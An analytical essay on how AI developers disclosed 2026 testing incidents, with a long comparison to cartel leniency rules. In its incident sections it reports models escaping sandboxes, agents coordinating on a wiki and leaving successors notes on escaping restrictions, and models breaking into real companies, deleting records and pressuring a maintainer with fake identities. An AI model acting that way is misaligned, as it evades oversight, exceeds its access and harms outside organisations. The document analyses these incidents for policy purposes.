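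OpenAI may also have told a regulator before it told the public. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki. A spokesperson would not say when the report was filed, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* called the timing "the whole question". A filing in August would mean that OpenAI had told the authority with the best claim to the news while withholding it from the public and the US Congress, whereas a filing on 5 September would mean that it was reacting to a news story.

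OpenAI said in its defence that it had treated the wiki posts as misalignment, meaning that a model does not follow its developers' intentions, whereas the Hugging Face breach had followed the usual procedure for security incidents. It said it had already disclosed similar cases of misalignment. It added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting them, and promised to publish one. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that the distinction is real, because the breach had security consequences for another company and the wiki posts looked more like a research finding.

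The distinction is partly reasonable. The posts did far less damage than the breach, and a researcher who saw them might well have thought of writing a paper before considering whether anyone had been harmed. But the label also determined who would be told about them. A security team that finds an intrusion works out whose systems are affected and contacts the owner, whereas a research team has nobody in particular to contact. At least one person at DSEWiki, the moderator who was deleting pages while the agents copied them, would have wanted to know.

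Whether this was concealment depends on who was entitled to be told. The moderator seems to have had the clearest claim. Members of Congress who had asked about similar incidents also had a good claim, and the general public had a weaker one.

### Whether the breach made the wiki harder to admit

If OpenAI had disclosed the wiki posts in June, the news would have been an odd story about AI agents cheating on a test. By August, it would have been a second case of the company's agents escaping supervision and coordinating through a message board. Fifteen state attorneys general had by then written to OpenAI, and dozens of members of Congress were asking it for information. The company was also about to release Astra, a model whose reasoning its own researchers considered harder to monitor, so it was a bad time to admit that earlier agents had been trading tips on how to hide their behaviour.

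The earlier cost model can show the effect, again with invented figures. Suppose admitting the wiki posts in June would have cost OpenAI 1, and being caught hiding them would have added a penalty of 9. Silence has the lower expected cost as long as the chance of discovery is below 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. If the breach raised the cost of admission to 4 and the penalty stayed at 9, that threshold rises to 4/(4 + 9), or about 31 per cent.

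But the breach also made discovery more likely. It led Von Arx and Byrd to look for agents, and it led reporters to call OpenAI's employees. The posts were on a public website under names like "OpenAIResearcher". Willison could not see why OpenAI would try to cover up something anyone could already find on the internet. A cover-up also makes little sense under the cost model, unless the people deciding thought nobody would look at an abandoned German wiki.

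OpenAI also volunteered some lesser incidents during the crisis. On 20 July, the day it linked its models to the Hugging Face breach, it published an account of another internal model that had escaped its sandbox, as Booth noted. On 28 July it said that its models had used exposed passwords to enter four accounts on other services during the breach, and a few more in other tests. A company afraid of every additional admission would not have volunteered these incidents. Disclosing a minor incident may even do the company little harm when a much worse story is already in the news, since few people will read far enough to learn about it.

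Both of those disclosures came before the states' letter of 3 August and the congressional request of 10 August. If OpenAI's leaders learned about the wiki in August, they were deciding whether to disclose it after seeing how officials had reacted to the first admission. That fits the idea that the first crisis made the second harder to admit. It also fits simpler explanations, such as overworked executives putting a lesser problem aside, or staff honestly thinking of the posts as research. Reuters' sources linked the timing of the silence to the breach, but its reporting does not establish the motive. The breach probably made the wiki harder to admit, though this may not be why OpenAI kept quiet.

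OpenAI's silence also drew criticism once it came out. Nolan's headline in Fortune was as much about OpenAI staying quiet for weeks as about what the agents had done. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague, Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the European Union. Critics would have had none of these complaints if OpenAI had added a paragraph about the wiki to its August report. A spokesperson said that the posts had nothing to do with Hugging Face and would not have belonged there. They may not have belonged in that report, but OpenAI could have published the paragraph elsewhere.

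### Letters, subpoenas and hearings

The first official response came on 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI's announcement. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts, from states including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They asked the company to preserve 11 categories of evidence, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop its advanced hacking tests until it showed that it could run them safely.

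The attorneys general accused OpenAI of failing to control its models and of failing to notice the attack until Hugging Face had detected it and gone to the FBI. (Booth had reported that Hugging Face went to local police, and Hugging Face mentioned only "law enforcement agencies".) They did not accuse OpenAI of disclosing late. Much of their evidence came from OpenAI. They quoted its 21 July statement on the tests' missing safety filters and used its own description of the tests they told it to stop. They also relied on press reports, including one about notes in which an agent had explained to its successors how to escape OpenAI's restrictions.

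Casar led the congressional request of 10 August to OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), the Office of Rep. Greg Casar said that both companies had replied by 2 September and that neither had been open enough. A week later, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions and called its decision to continue testing after detecting the agents' behaviour reckless (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). OpenAI had described that decision in its own technical report two weeks before Hawley sent his questions.

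California announced a formal investigation of the breach in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Alabama, one of the 15 states behind the August letter, also opened an investigation. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported.

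California began its investigation before the wiki story broke, so OpenAI's silence about the wiki cannot have prompted it. If OpenAI had also stayed silent about the Hugging Face breach, investigators would still have become involved before long, because the victim had already gone to the police. OpenAI's disclosure of the breach probably brought the investigations forward by days or weeks and gave officials more to quote.

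### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The state relies on two older areas of law. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices, and the doctrine of public nuisance lets the government act against conduct that harms the community at large.

Most of the complaint's introduction concerns how OpenAI tested its models. Bonta alleges that the company removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, ran them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by assuring it that such tests were run under strict control and constant supervision.

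Bonta's office also cites the other incidents to argue that the breach was part of a pattern. It lists intrusions into databases of computer code, informational websites and foreign government databases holding health information. It alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing".

That number came from OpenAI itself. It is hard to interpret because a developer that counts every forbidden website visit as a loss of control will report a much higher figure than one that counts only intrusions. Some of the 80 may have been trivial, but a reader of the complaint cannot tell. Bonta blames OpenAI for this, alleging that the company "thwarted" the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to subpoenas with some public information, blog posts,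 and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement to CNBC, quoted by Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the company said it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand its models' behaviour. It cited its technical report, an independent report it had commissioned, and its notices to affected organisations. It also said the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer had found. No court has yet decided between the two accounts. They may conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI has published a great deal about the Hugging Face breach, while the state's complaint is mainly about what the company won't say about the other incidents.

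The fines may be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and the complaint names two parts of OpenAI. If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be 80 × $2,500 × 2, or $400,000. If it instead counted misleading statements, or the people who saw them, the total would be far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to return money that people and organisations lost, and is seeking court orders against the practices it objects to. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company more than the fines.

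### What the next developer might conclude

California may be punishing OpenAI for withholding information. The complaint accuses the company of obstruction and deception, and it names no other AI developer, although Anthropic had also reported that its models broke into other organisations' systems. If so, the next developer should give the state a complete list of incidents early, with enough detail to show which ones mattered, and could then expect gentler treatment than OpenAI received.

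Or the state may be using a company's own disclosures against it. OpenAI supplied the figure of 80, which Bonta's office used as evidence of danger. The 15 attorneys general had already based a demand on OpenAI's July statement, and Hawley criticised a decision that OpenAI described in its August report. The Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed Anthropic as well, despite that company's voluntary disclosures. A developer that reads events this way will avoid compiling a total, have lawyers run its investigations so that it can try to keep the findings confidential, and publish as little as it can.

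We can weigh these readings by asking what would remain of the suit without each kind of evidence. If OpenAI had answered every question in the subpoena, California could still have sued over unsafe testing and misleading assurances. The California Attorney General's press release announcing the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), opens with the charge that OpenAI knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. If OpenAI had disclosed nothing, the state would still have known about the breach, which Hugging Face had reported, and the wiki posts, which researchers had found. But it would have known much less about the warnings of May and June, and it would not have had the figure of 80.

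So the suit seems to be mainly about how OpenAI ran its tests. Withholding information made the company's position worse, and its disclosures supplied some of the evidence. Other disputes may also have played a part. Florida's attorney general, who signed the August letter, had sued OpenAI over harm to consumers in June, before the breach.

The two readings can also reinforce each other. Within two weeks of OpenAI's first statement, 15 states quoted it in a letter threatening legal action. A cautious lawyer would then have advised giving the next investigator as little as possible, and California treated that reticence as obstruction. OpenAI ended up with perhaps the worst combination, giving the state an alarming number without the details that might have made it less alarming.

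Developers have to guess which reading is right for now, but later events should help show it. If California is punishing silence, it will probably leave Anthropic alone or treat it mildly, and any settlement with OpenAI will probably give the company credit for the reports it published. If the state is using disclosures to find evidence, the next developer to publish a count of its incidents will probably receive a subpoena soon afterwards, and technical reports across the industry will probably become shorter and vaguer. The penalties that Smalley describes depend on the number of violations, with no stated reduction for a company that reports them early or in full.

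The guess matters most for incidents that nobody else has noticed. When a victim has already found the intrusion and gone to the police, as Hugging Face had, a developer loses little by coming forward quickly, whatever the state's attitude. But some of the 80 episodes in the complaint may have been known only to OpenAI. Disclosing an incident like that tells a prosecutor something the prosecutor would never have learned otherwise, and California's suit gives the developer a new reason to say nothing.

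## Four developers and one testing company

When a developer hires another company to run a test, that company may also learn what went wrong. In the summer of 2026 four developers were in this position with Irregular, a start-up with offices in Israel and the United States that tests how well AI models can hack. During its exercises, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations. Irregular later confirmed that one fault caused the breaches and that it had told the developers in late July, as Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. The four companies informed the public separately.

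The exercises were capture-the-flag tests against made-up companies. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet. In one exercise, the made-up company shared its name with a real website, so a model that couldn't reach the made-up target could find the real site and attack it instead.

Accounts differ on who was at fault. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, while Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. According to a source in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures, so each side had a different idea of how the tests would use the internet. A shared mistake like this can give each party a reason to leave the explanation to the other.

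### Who knew, and when

| Developer | Date of incidents | Learned of them | Told the victims | Told the public | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three from April onwards, one in January | 23–24 July, from its own records (the January one in August) | 27 July, but had not reached one by 30 July | 30 July (the January one later) | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Not published | 29 July, from Irregular | By 4 August | 4 August | OpenAI |
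| Meta | Not published | Late July, from Irregular | Not published | 5 August | The press |
| Google | May | Late July, from Irregular | Not published | 18 September | The press |

Irregular's statement that it notified the developers fits three of the four. The exception is Anthropic, which found the intrusions in its own records and told Irregular on 27 July. Anthropic says that neither company had known about the open connection before. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face had prompted Anthropic's search, so it seems to have led to OpenAI learning of another breach eight days later. Without that announcement, Google might not have known about its own incidents by the end of July either.

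OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that a model had attacked a real website it mistook for part of the exercise, then found and used the site's administrator passwords. Irregular was still checking, but had so far found no effect beyond the site's own data. OpenAI published the account six days after hearing about the incident.

The next day, Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported in The Information that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the breach but would not give further details of what the model had done, according to a WUWM radio report (2026). Meta may have been preparing its own announcement. It had known about the breach for only about a week, and PYMNTS's *Meta Model's Hack Mirrors Previous OpenAI and Anthropic Security Breaches* reported that Meta planned to publish its findings.

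Disclosing after the press had reported the story seems to have done Meta little harm with at least one official. On 7 August, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester sent Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a long list of questions. Blunt Rochester (2026) nevertheless thanked Meta for sharing its preliminary findings and called its statement a disclosure, without mentioning that reporters had the story first. She did ask when Meta had notified the victim, whether it had told any federal agency, and whether there were earlier incidents it had not disclosed.

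### Google's silence

Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal had the story. On 18 September it confirmed that Gemini, its main AI model, had entered three companies' systems in May. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* that the model guessed passwords in one case and used login details left in public code repositories in the other two.

The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google felt the incidents did not require public disclosure. This may be because, by its account in September, there had been no damage, it had notified the affected organisations, and Gemini had stopped in each case once it recognised that the target was real. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the team had also worked with its testing partner on changes to the tests.

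This is a reasonable case as far as the victims are concerned, because they had the strongest claim to the news and could act on it, and Google told them. But Google has not said when. If it told the three companies in the first days of August, its public silence left them little worse off, but if it waited until September, they were exposed for weeks after Google knew.

Critics mostly objected to the silence itself. In *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), TechSpot added to the headline that Google "kept it quiet for months", and complained that the company had named neither the victims nor the version of Gemini involved. "Months" is a little unfair, because by September the hacks were four months old but Google had known about them for about seven weeks.

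A better objection than the length of the delay is that it left lawmakers judging how widespread the problem was from an incomplete list. In a letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester cited breaches at three developers to argue for federal testing standards and disclosure rules. Google had by then known for about a week that there was a fourth, and telling its victims could not correct the lawmakers' list.

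Outsiders also could not examine Google's most reassuring claim, that the model stopped by itself. Anthropic had said the same in July about one of its research models. When Anthropic later re-ran that model from various points in the incident, the model kept attacking in most of the re-runs, and the company concluded that the original stop may have been luck. Gemini may be more reliable, but three stops described in a press statement are weak evidence of that.

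### The first and the last to speak

Anthropic was the first of the four developers to disclose breaches in Irregular's tests, and Google was the last. If delay makes disclosure more damaging, Google should have had a worse reception than Anthropic, but the evidence is mixed.

Early reports on Anthropic treated the news as a discovery. The Inquirer (2026) reported that neither the company nor its victims had noticed the intrusions before that week. By the time OpenAI and Meta followed, such news was no longer novel. On 5 August the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) greeted OpenAI's account with "And another one" and created a tag to track accidental cyberattacks. He greeted Meta's breach with "Stop me if you've heard this one before" a day later.

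Reports on Google were often milder about the hacking. Moon (2026) wrote in a headline that Gemini had "also" escaped its testing environment, and Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, thought the details pointed to human error. Constantin argued that the four cases together were more about managing a supplier than about what the models could do. But Google, unlike Anthropic, also faced the complaint that it had known and said nothing.

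Officials responded more visibly to Anthropic. It received Casar's congressional request within 11 days of its announcement, as well as one of the Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas. By 10 August, the early disclosures had raised wide concern and lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Lieu of California. No comparable letter to Google seems to have become public, though officials may have asked questions privately.

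Share prices offer little evidence of what disclosure costs a company. Anthropic was privately held in July, so it had no share price to fall. *Google's Gemini AI Hack Leaves GOOG Shares Unmoved* (Holloway, 2026) reported no reaction, but it was published on Saturday 19 September, before investors had had a normal trading day to respond to Google's confirmation. By the following Wednesday, shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, were down 3.8 per cent on the week, according to *Google Says Gemini Hacked 3 Companies on Its Own* (Terzo, 2026). That is roughly $160 billion for a company worth about $4.1 trillion. However, Terzo did not show that the hacks caused the fall, and large companies' shares often move that much in a week. Terzo also thought the episode might help Google sell security products.

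The incidents also differed. One Anthropic model extracted passwords and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data, and Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records. Another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Google reported no damage. Its milder reception could be due to the milder incident, so it isn't evidence that timing mattered.

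Anthropic also gave outsiders far more to criticise than Google did, because it published much more. Its long July account described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It later revised the account, finding that its models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had acted recklessly. It blamed the earlier reading partly on its wish to disclose quickly. The later finding also weakens Constantin's supplier argument, since the open connection explains how the models reached real companies but not why some of the models kept going.

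Other events in the meantime made officials and reporters more attentive. After the Hugging Face breach, officials were alert to Anthropic's news in July. In September, OpenAI's silence about the wiki posts made reporters watch for other companies that kept quiet. Google's confirmation came two weeks after the OpenAI story, which may be one reason Google's own silence drew attention.

### Whether it paid to come later

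Disclosing later probably did a developer less harm in one respect, because each new breach was less surprising than the one before. In an invented example, suppose a developer suffers 10 units of harm if it discloses first and only 4 if it discloses after its rivals. If a newspaper exposes it while it waits, it suffers another 8. The average harm from waiting is then 4 + 8q, where q is the chance of exposure. This is less than 10 as long as q is below 75 per cent, so a developer could accept quite a high risk of exposure to avoid going first.

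If every developer reasoned like this, none would disclose an incident. But Anthropic made its incidents public within a week of finding them, so it either did not reason this way or also weighed other things, such as its reputation for safety or the people affected.

The benefit of disclosing after its rivals does not explain Google's seven weeks of silence. Willison was already joking about these announcements on 5 August. If Google had published that week, it would have had most of that benefit and avoided a headline about its silence. After that, waiting could help only if the story never came out or public interest faded much further.

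Google's delay may still have added little to the cost of disclosure. By 7 August, Irregular had cut off internet access for the models it tested, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). If Google had also told the victims by then, they could repair their systems, and no further harm was building up for which the company might have to answer. A developer that kept the news from its victims as well would not have had this protection.

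### A secret with several holders

Google could not keep the incidents secret on its own, because Irregular knew about them, and so did the three companies once Google had contacted them. Suppose each of these four had a one-in-ten chance of revealing the incidents in any month, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would reveal them is 34 per cent in the first month (1 − 0.9⁴) and 57 per cent over two months. A developer that estimated only the risk of a leak by its own staff would badly underestimate q.

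In reality the chances were not independent, because each public statement made it easier to guess that there were more cases. On 30 July Anthropic named Irregular, and any reporter could then ask which other developers used it. On 4 August OpenAI mentioned that Irregular had communicated about related incidents at other developers. On 6 August, The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quoted an Irregular spokesperson calling Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed.

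The victims may also have been able to make the connection. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each attacked a real organisation because it shared a name with a made-up one. Nobody has named these organisations, so they may be different, but Irregular could have used the same exercise for several developers. If so, the same organisation may have heard from two or three developers about nearly identical break-ins.

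Whether each developer could keep its incidents secret therefore depended on choices that the others made for their own reasons. Authorities that investigate cartels exploit this kind of dependence by rewarding the first member to confess. Anthropic had no such reward. Google still kept its incidents out of the news for 50 days after Anthropic named the contractor they shared, so waiting can look sensible even when another developer's disclosure could expose the secret.

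Irregular was best placed to tell the public, because only it had dealt with all four developers over the fault. When Semafor described breaches involving three developers on 7 August, Irregular had already told Google about a fourth set. It had an obvious reason not to volunteer this, because developers are its customers and would hesitate to hire a tester that announced their accidents. It did tell the developers promptly, which allowed OpenAI to publish within a week, but it let each company decide whether to tell the public.

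The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) responded differently when its own test went wrong that same month. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the test's limits, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

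These actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's security monitoring raised an alert on the 28th, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and the public on 4 August, a week after the alert. OpenAI published its own account the same day. Before publishing, AISI notified GitHub, which hosted the software project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind.

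AISI is a public body that exists to find such risks, so it does not need developers' fees. It also had its own mistakes to explain, which may have made it easier to publish without seeming to accuse anyone. Neither developer could have kept the incident quiet once AISI decided to announce it.

Private testers could have a similar effect if they had to report serious incidents to a regulator themselves. A developer would then gain nothing by withholding an incident from that regulator, and the tester could tell an unhappy developer that it had no choice but to report. But developers might respond by running their riskiest tests in-house, where no outside company would know if a model got out.

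## Cartels: immunity for the first to confess

A cartel is a group of rival firms that secretly agree not to compete, usually by fixing prices, rigging bids or dividing up customers. Customers overpay, but they see only the price, which could be high for innocent reasons. Most of the people who know the real reason are profiting from it. *Cornerstones Of An Effective Leniency Program* (Hammond, 2004) lists precautions that cartel members take, such as using code names and prepaid calling cards, falsifying documents and hiding incriminating papers in attics. Hammond was then director of criminal enforcement at the Antitrust Division, the part of the US Justice Department that prosecutes cartels. None of these precautions stops a member's own partners from reporting it, and antitrust authorities have built a reporting system that relies on this.

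### From a possible pardon to a certain one

The Division first offered leniency in 1978. A firm that confessed before an investigation began could escape prosecution, but prosecutors decided case by case whether to grant leniency. The programme drew about one application a year and uncovered no international cartels.

In August 1993 the Division replaced it with the US Department of Justice's *Corporate Leniency Policy*, which automatically gave a firm immunity from criminal charges if it confessed before an investigation began and the Division had not heard about the cartel from anyone else. The firm also had to have stopped taking part promptly after discovering the offence, and it had to cooperate fully and compensate victims where possible. Firms that had led the cartel or forced others to join did not qualify. Directors and employees who admitted their part and helped the investigation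 also escaped prosecution. The first firm to come forward after an investigation had begun could still qualify if prosecutors did not yet have enough evidence to convict it, but its employees then had no guarantee of immunity.

By Hammond's count, applications had risen nearly twenty-fold by 2004. The certainty of a pardon may not explain the whole increase, because penalties rose at the same time and made a pardon worth far more than it had been in 1978. *Detecting And Deterring Cartel Activity Through An Effective Leniency Program* (Hammond, 2000) reports that the largest American antitrust fine before the reform was under $3 million, and that by 2000 five companies had paid $100 million or more. But Hammond was sure that discretion had ruined the old programme. The Division was willing to pardon some firms it would have preferred to prosecute, so that lawyers could tell the next client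 exactly what to expect.

The protection for individuals creates a second race, inside the company. An employee who reports a cartel before an investigation starts can get immunity without the company, which then can't get automatic immunity because the Division has already heard from another source. Hammond imagines a secretary who tells the company's lawyers about passing on calls and draft price lists to a competitor. Even if the managers are innocent and would happily see the guilty executive go to prison, they have to hurry, because either the executive or the secretary may reach the Division first. Few individuals apply, but Hammond thought the policy was valuable mainly because it frightened companies into applying.

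A company that has just heard from the secretary doesn't know much yet. If it finishes its internal investigation before calling the Division, a rival may beat it by a few hours, as has happened several times. The company can prevent this by getting a marker, because while it holds one, nobody else can get one for the same conspiracy. The 1993 policy does not mention markers, but they are now the first step of an application, according to the US Department of Justice's *Criminal Enforcement* (2022). To get one, the company says that it has found some evidence of its own violation, describes the conduct in general terms, names the industry or product, and identifies itself. It then gathers enough evidence to earn a conditional leniency letter, and usually gets a final letter once the prosecutions are over.

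A marker fixes the rules that apply to a firm as well as its place in line. The US Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Leniency Policy* (2025) states that the Division judges each application under the version of the policy in force when the applicant received its marker. A firm that comes forward need not worry that officials will tighten the conditions while it is still investigating its own conduct.

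### Why each firm fears the other

Suppose two firms have fixed prices and each would be fined $100 million if convicted (the figures in this example are invented). If both stay silent, there is still a 10 per cent chance that the authorities find out, so silence costs each firm $10 million on average. The first to confess pays nothing and the other pays the full fine. If both decide to confess, each has an even chance of being first.

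| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | A pays 10, B pays 10 | A pays 100, B pays 0 |
| A confesses | A pays 0, B pays 100 | A pays 50, B pays 50 |

Confessing saves A 10 if B stays silent and 50 if B confesses. So A should confess whatever it expects B to do, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both confess and pay 50 each on average, when they would have paid only 10 each if both had stayed silent.

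The 1978 programme was flawed because prosecutors might refuse to reward a confession. On the same figures, if A trusts B to keep quiet, A's expected loss is 10 if it stays silent and 100 multiplied by the chance of refusal if it confesses. Confessing would make sense only if A were more than 90 per cent sure of its pardon.

The table leaves out the profits of a cartel that is still running, which give its members a good reason to stay silent. In the table, the firms are also strangers who choose once, but real cartel members may have worked together for ten years and come to trust each other. Hammond describes how that trust can fail when five members are due to hold an emergency meeting and one does not turn up. The other four have to decide whether he missed his plane or has gone to the government.

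### A second secret

Hoffmann-La Roche, a Swiss drug company, passed up an unusually clear chance to confess. In 1997 it pleaded guilty to fixing the price of citric acid and paid $14 million. Prosecutors told it they were also investigating vitamins and invited it to cooperate. Its executives denied knowing of a vitamin cartel while they continued to lead one. Rhône-Poulenc, a French member of the cartel, later confessed and paid no criminal fine. Hoffmann-La Roche paid $500 million, and three of its European executives served time in American prisons.

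Rhône-Poulenc confessed partly because it feared a partner would confess first, and partly because it could see investigators getting closer. The Division had been investigating the industry for more than two years and had already uncovered cartels in several smaller vitamin markets. Leniency seems to work best as a supplement to ordinary investigation.

The Division also developed a policy called Amnesty Plus for companies in Hoffmann-La Roche's position. A firm already under investigation for one cartel can report another, receive immunity for the second and get an extra discount on its fine for the first. If it knows about the second cartel and says nothing, prosecutors ask the court for a heavier sentence. The German chemicals company Hoechst paid $12 million over a cartel that affected only $17 million of its sales. Hammond says the company would have paid nothing had it reported the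 cartel during an earlier prosecution.

Once a company is under investigation for one loss of control, it has a new reason to hide the next, as OpenAI may have had with the wiki posts. A regulator could reverse that incentive by promising more leniency on the known incident for each unknown one the company reports.

### Europe's graded reductions

The European Commission has run a leniency programme since 1996, and at first it was less generous. Hammond explained in 2000 that a firm that confessed before an investigation could expect a reduction of between 75 and 100 per cent, and that the Commission decided the exact figure. In the example above, a firm that got 75 per cent off would pay 25 for confessing and only 10 for staying silent. The Commission made full immunity automatic for the first qualifying firm in 2002 and introduced a marker in 2006, according to its paper for the OECD (2014).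 Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025) notes that this marker, unlike the American one, is discretionary. A firm that has destroyed or falsified evidence cannot get immunity.

The two systems differ more in how they treat firms after the first. In the United States, later firms can negotiate a plea, but only the first gets leniency. Under the Commission's published scale, the next firm to provide evidence of significant value gets 30 to 50 per cent off its fine, the one after that 20 to 30 per cent, and any others up to 20 per cent, according to Mondaq, a legal publisher.

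These reductions make losing the race less frightening. If the second firm to confess gets 40 per cent off, A can wait to see whether B confesses, then follow and pay 60 instead of 100. A still does better by going first, but it loses less if it trusts B and B confesses. In return, the Commission gets more evidence. WilmerHale's *Disincentives to Leniency* (2018) argues that the first applicant's evidence is rarely enough to support a fine, and that evidence from later applicants is the main reason courts uphold most of the Commission's decisions. Landeo and Spier, in *Ordered Leniency*, tested graded reductions in an experiment and found that they still set off a race to confess.

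### How fast firms really confess

Officials often describe leniency as a race to confess, partly because a cartel member that believes this is more likely to confess. Gärtner and Zhou (2012), in *Delays in Leniency Application*, collected European cartel decisions from 1996 to 2012 and kept the 96 cartels for which they could establish the timing. At least one firm applied for leniency in 78 of them. More than three-quarters of the first applications came after the cartel had collapsed, and nearly 40 per cent came at least a year after the collapse. More than half came after the Commission had raided the companies' offices, when it already knew that something was wrong.

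Waiting was rational under the rules because a firm whose cartel had ended could still claim full immunity as long as nobody else had reported it. The firm could therefore delay confessing and avoid drawing attention. Some of these firms may not have been waiting at all, because Gärtner and Zhou measured the delay from the end of the cartel, and senior managers may have learned of the cartel much later.

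Certainty does seem to have helped. The average delay fell from 20 months under the 1996 programme to nine months after the Commission made immunity automatic. These averages include cartels where no firm had applied by the time the investigation or the old programme ended. The improvement remained when Gärtner and Zhou controlled for other influences, such as the Commission's staffing and the state of the economy.

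Later evidence gives more support to the idea of a race. WilmerHale wrote in 2018 that most investigations began with an immunity application. Borrell, García and colleagues (2024), in *Short and Long Run Effects of Leniency Programs on Cartel Stability*, count 75 such cases among the 104 European cases that the programme covered up to 2018. Gärtner and Zhou's sample includes no first application later than April 2008, so firms may have become quicker to apply as they came to trust the new rules. The two studies may also date the start of an investigation differently.

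### The 2022 rule against waiting

Until 2022, the American policy required a firm to stop its illegal conduct promptly but not to report it promptly. In April of that year, the US Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy and Issues Revised Plain Language Answers* (2022) announced that a company must also report the offence promptly after discovering it. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Division, warned boards that "sitting on their hands" would have real consequences. The rule was still in force in 2025.

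The delays in Europe make a good case for such a rule, because it stops firms from saving a confession until they need it. A company now risks losing its immunity by waiting after it learns of a cartel, even if it trusts its partners completely.

The rule works much less well for a company that has already waited. Immunity would have cut its fine from 100 to zero. If it has lost immunity, confessing may cost it nearly 100 while silence still costs 10, so it has a strong incentive to stay silent. A lateness fine creates the same problem for an AI developer, but the problem is worse under the cartel rule because the company loses its entire discount at once.

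The policy measures promptness from discovery, so a firm that first discovers a ten-year-old cartel today is not late. It may still worry about having to prove when it found out. The policy does not define "promptly" as a number of days, and a company's lawyers cannot be certain that nobody in authority read a revealing email in 2019. Lawyers commenting on the change in JD Supra's *DOJ Updates Antitrust Leniency FAQs* asked whether the Division was making its requirements for applicants stricter. The question is awkward because Hammond attributed the programme's success to predictability. The Division also seems to have stopped granting anonymous markers in 2022, according to another note on JD Supra, so a company can no longer reserve its place before giving its name.

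The 1993 policy instead made leniency harder to get for firms outside the automatic category as the Division came closer to having enough evidence for a conviction. This is roughly what Kaplow and Shavell recommend. Under the 2022 rule, a company can lose leniency for being slow even when the Division knows nothing about the cartel, which is when a confession would be most valuable. A smaller discount for slow reporters would have kept some of the pressure to report quickly while giving them less reason to stay silent.

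### Damages that immunity leaves in place

Leniency cancels the criminal penalty, but the cartel's customers can still sue the member that confessed, and it has already admitted what it did. American law normally lets customers recover three times what they lost, and each member can be liable for the harm done by the whole cartel.

Suppose each firm in the example overcharged its customers by 20, so that it would owe 60 in tripled damages if the cartel were exposed. (This ignores liability for the other firm's customers, which would increase the damages.) If A expects B to stay silent, confessing now costs A 60, while silence has an expected cost of 16, which is 10 per cent of 160. Without damages, confessing was better for A whatever B did, but now it is better only if A thinks the chance of B confessing is above 47 per cent.

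Under the US Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act of 2004, a firm that receives leniency and also helps the victims with their lawsuits owes only the actual losses from its own sales. In the example, the first firm to confess would owe 20 instead of 60. A should then confess if it sees more than about a 5 per cent chance that B will. A change to civil damages can therefore matter as much as immunity from prosecution, because it determines how much distrust is needed to start the race to confess.

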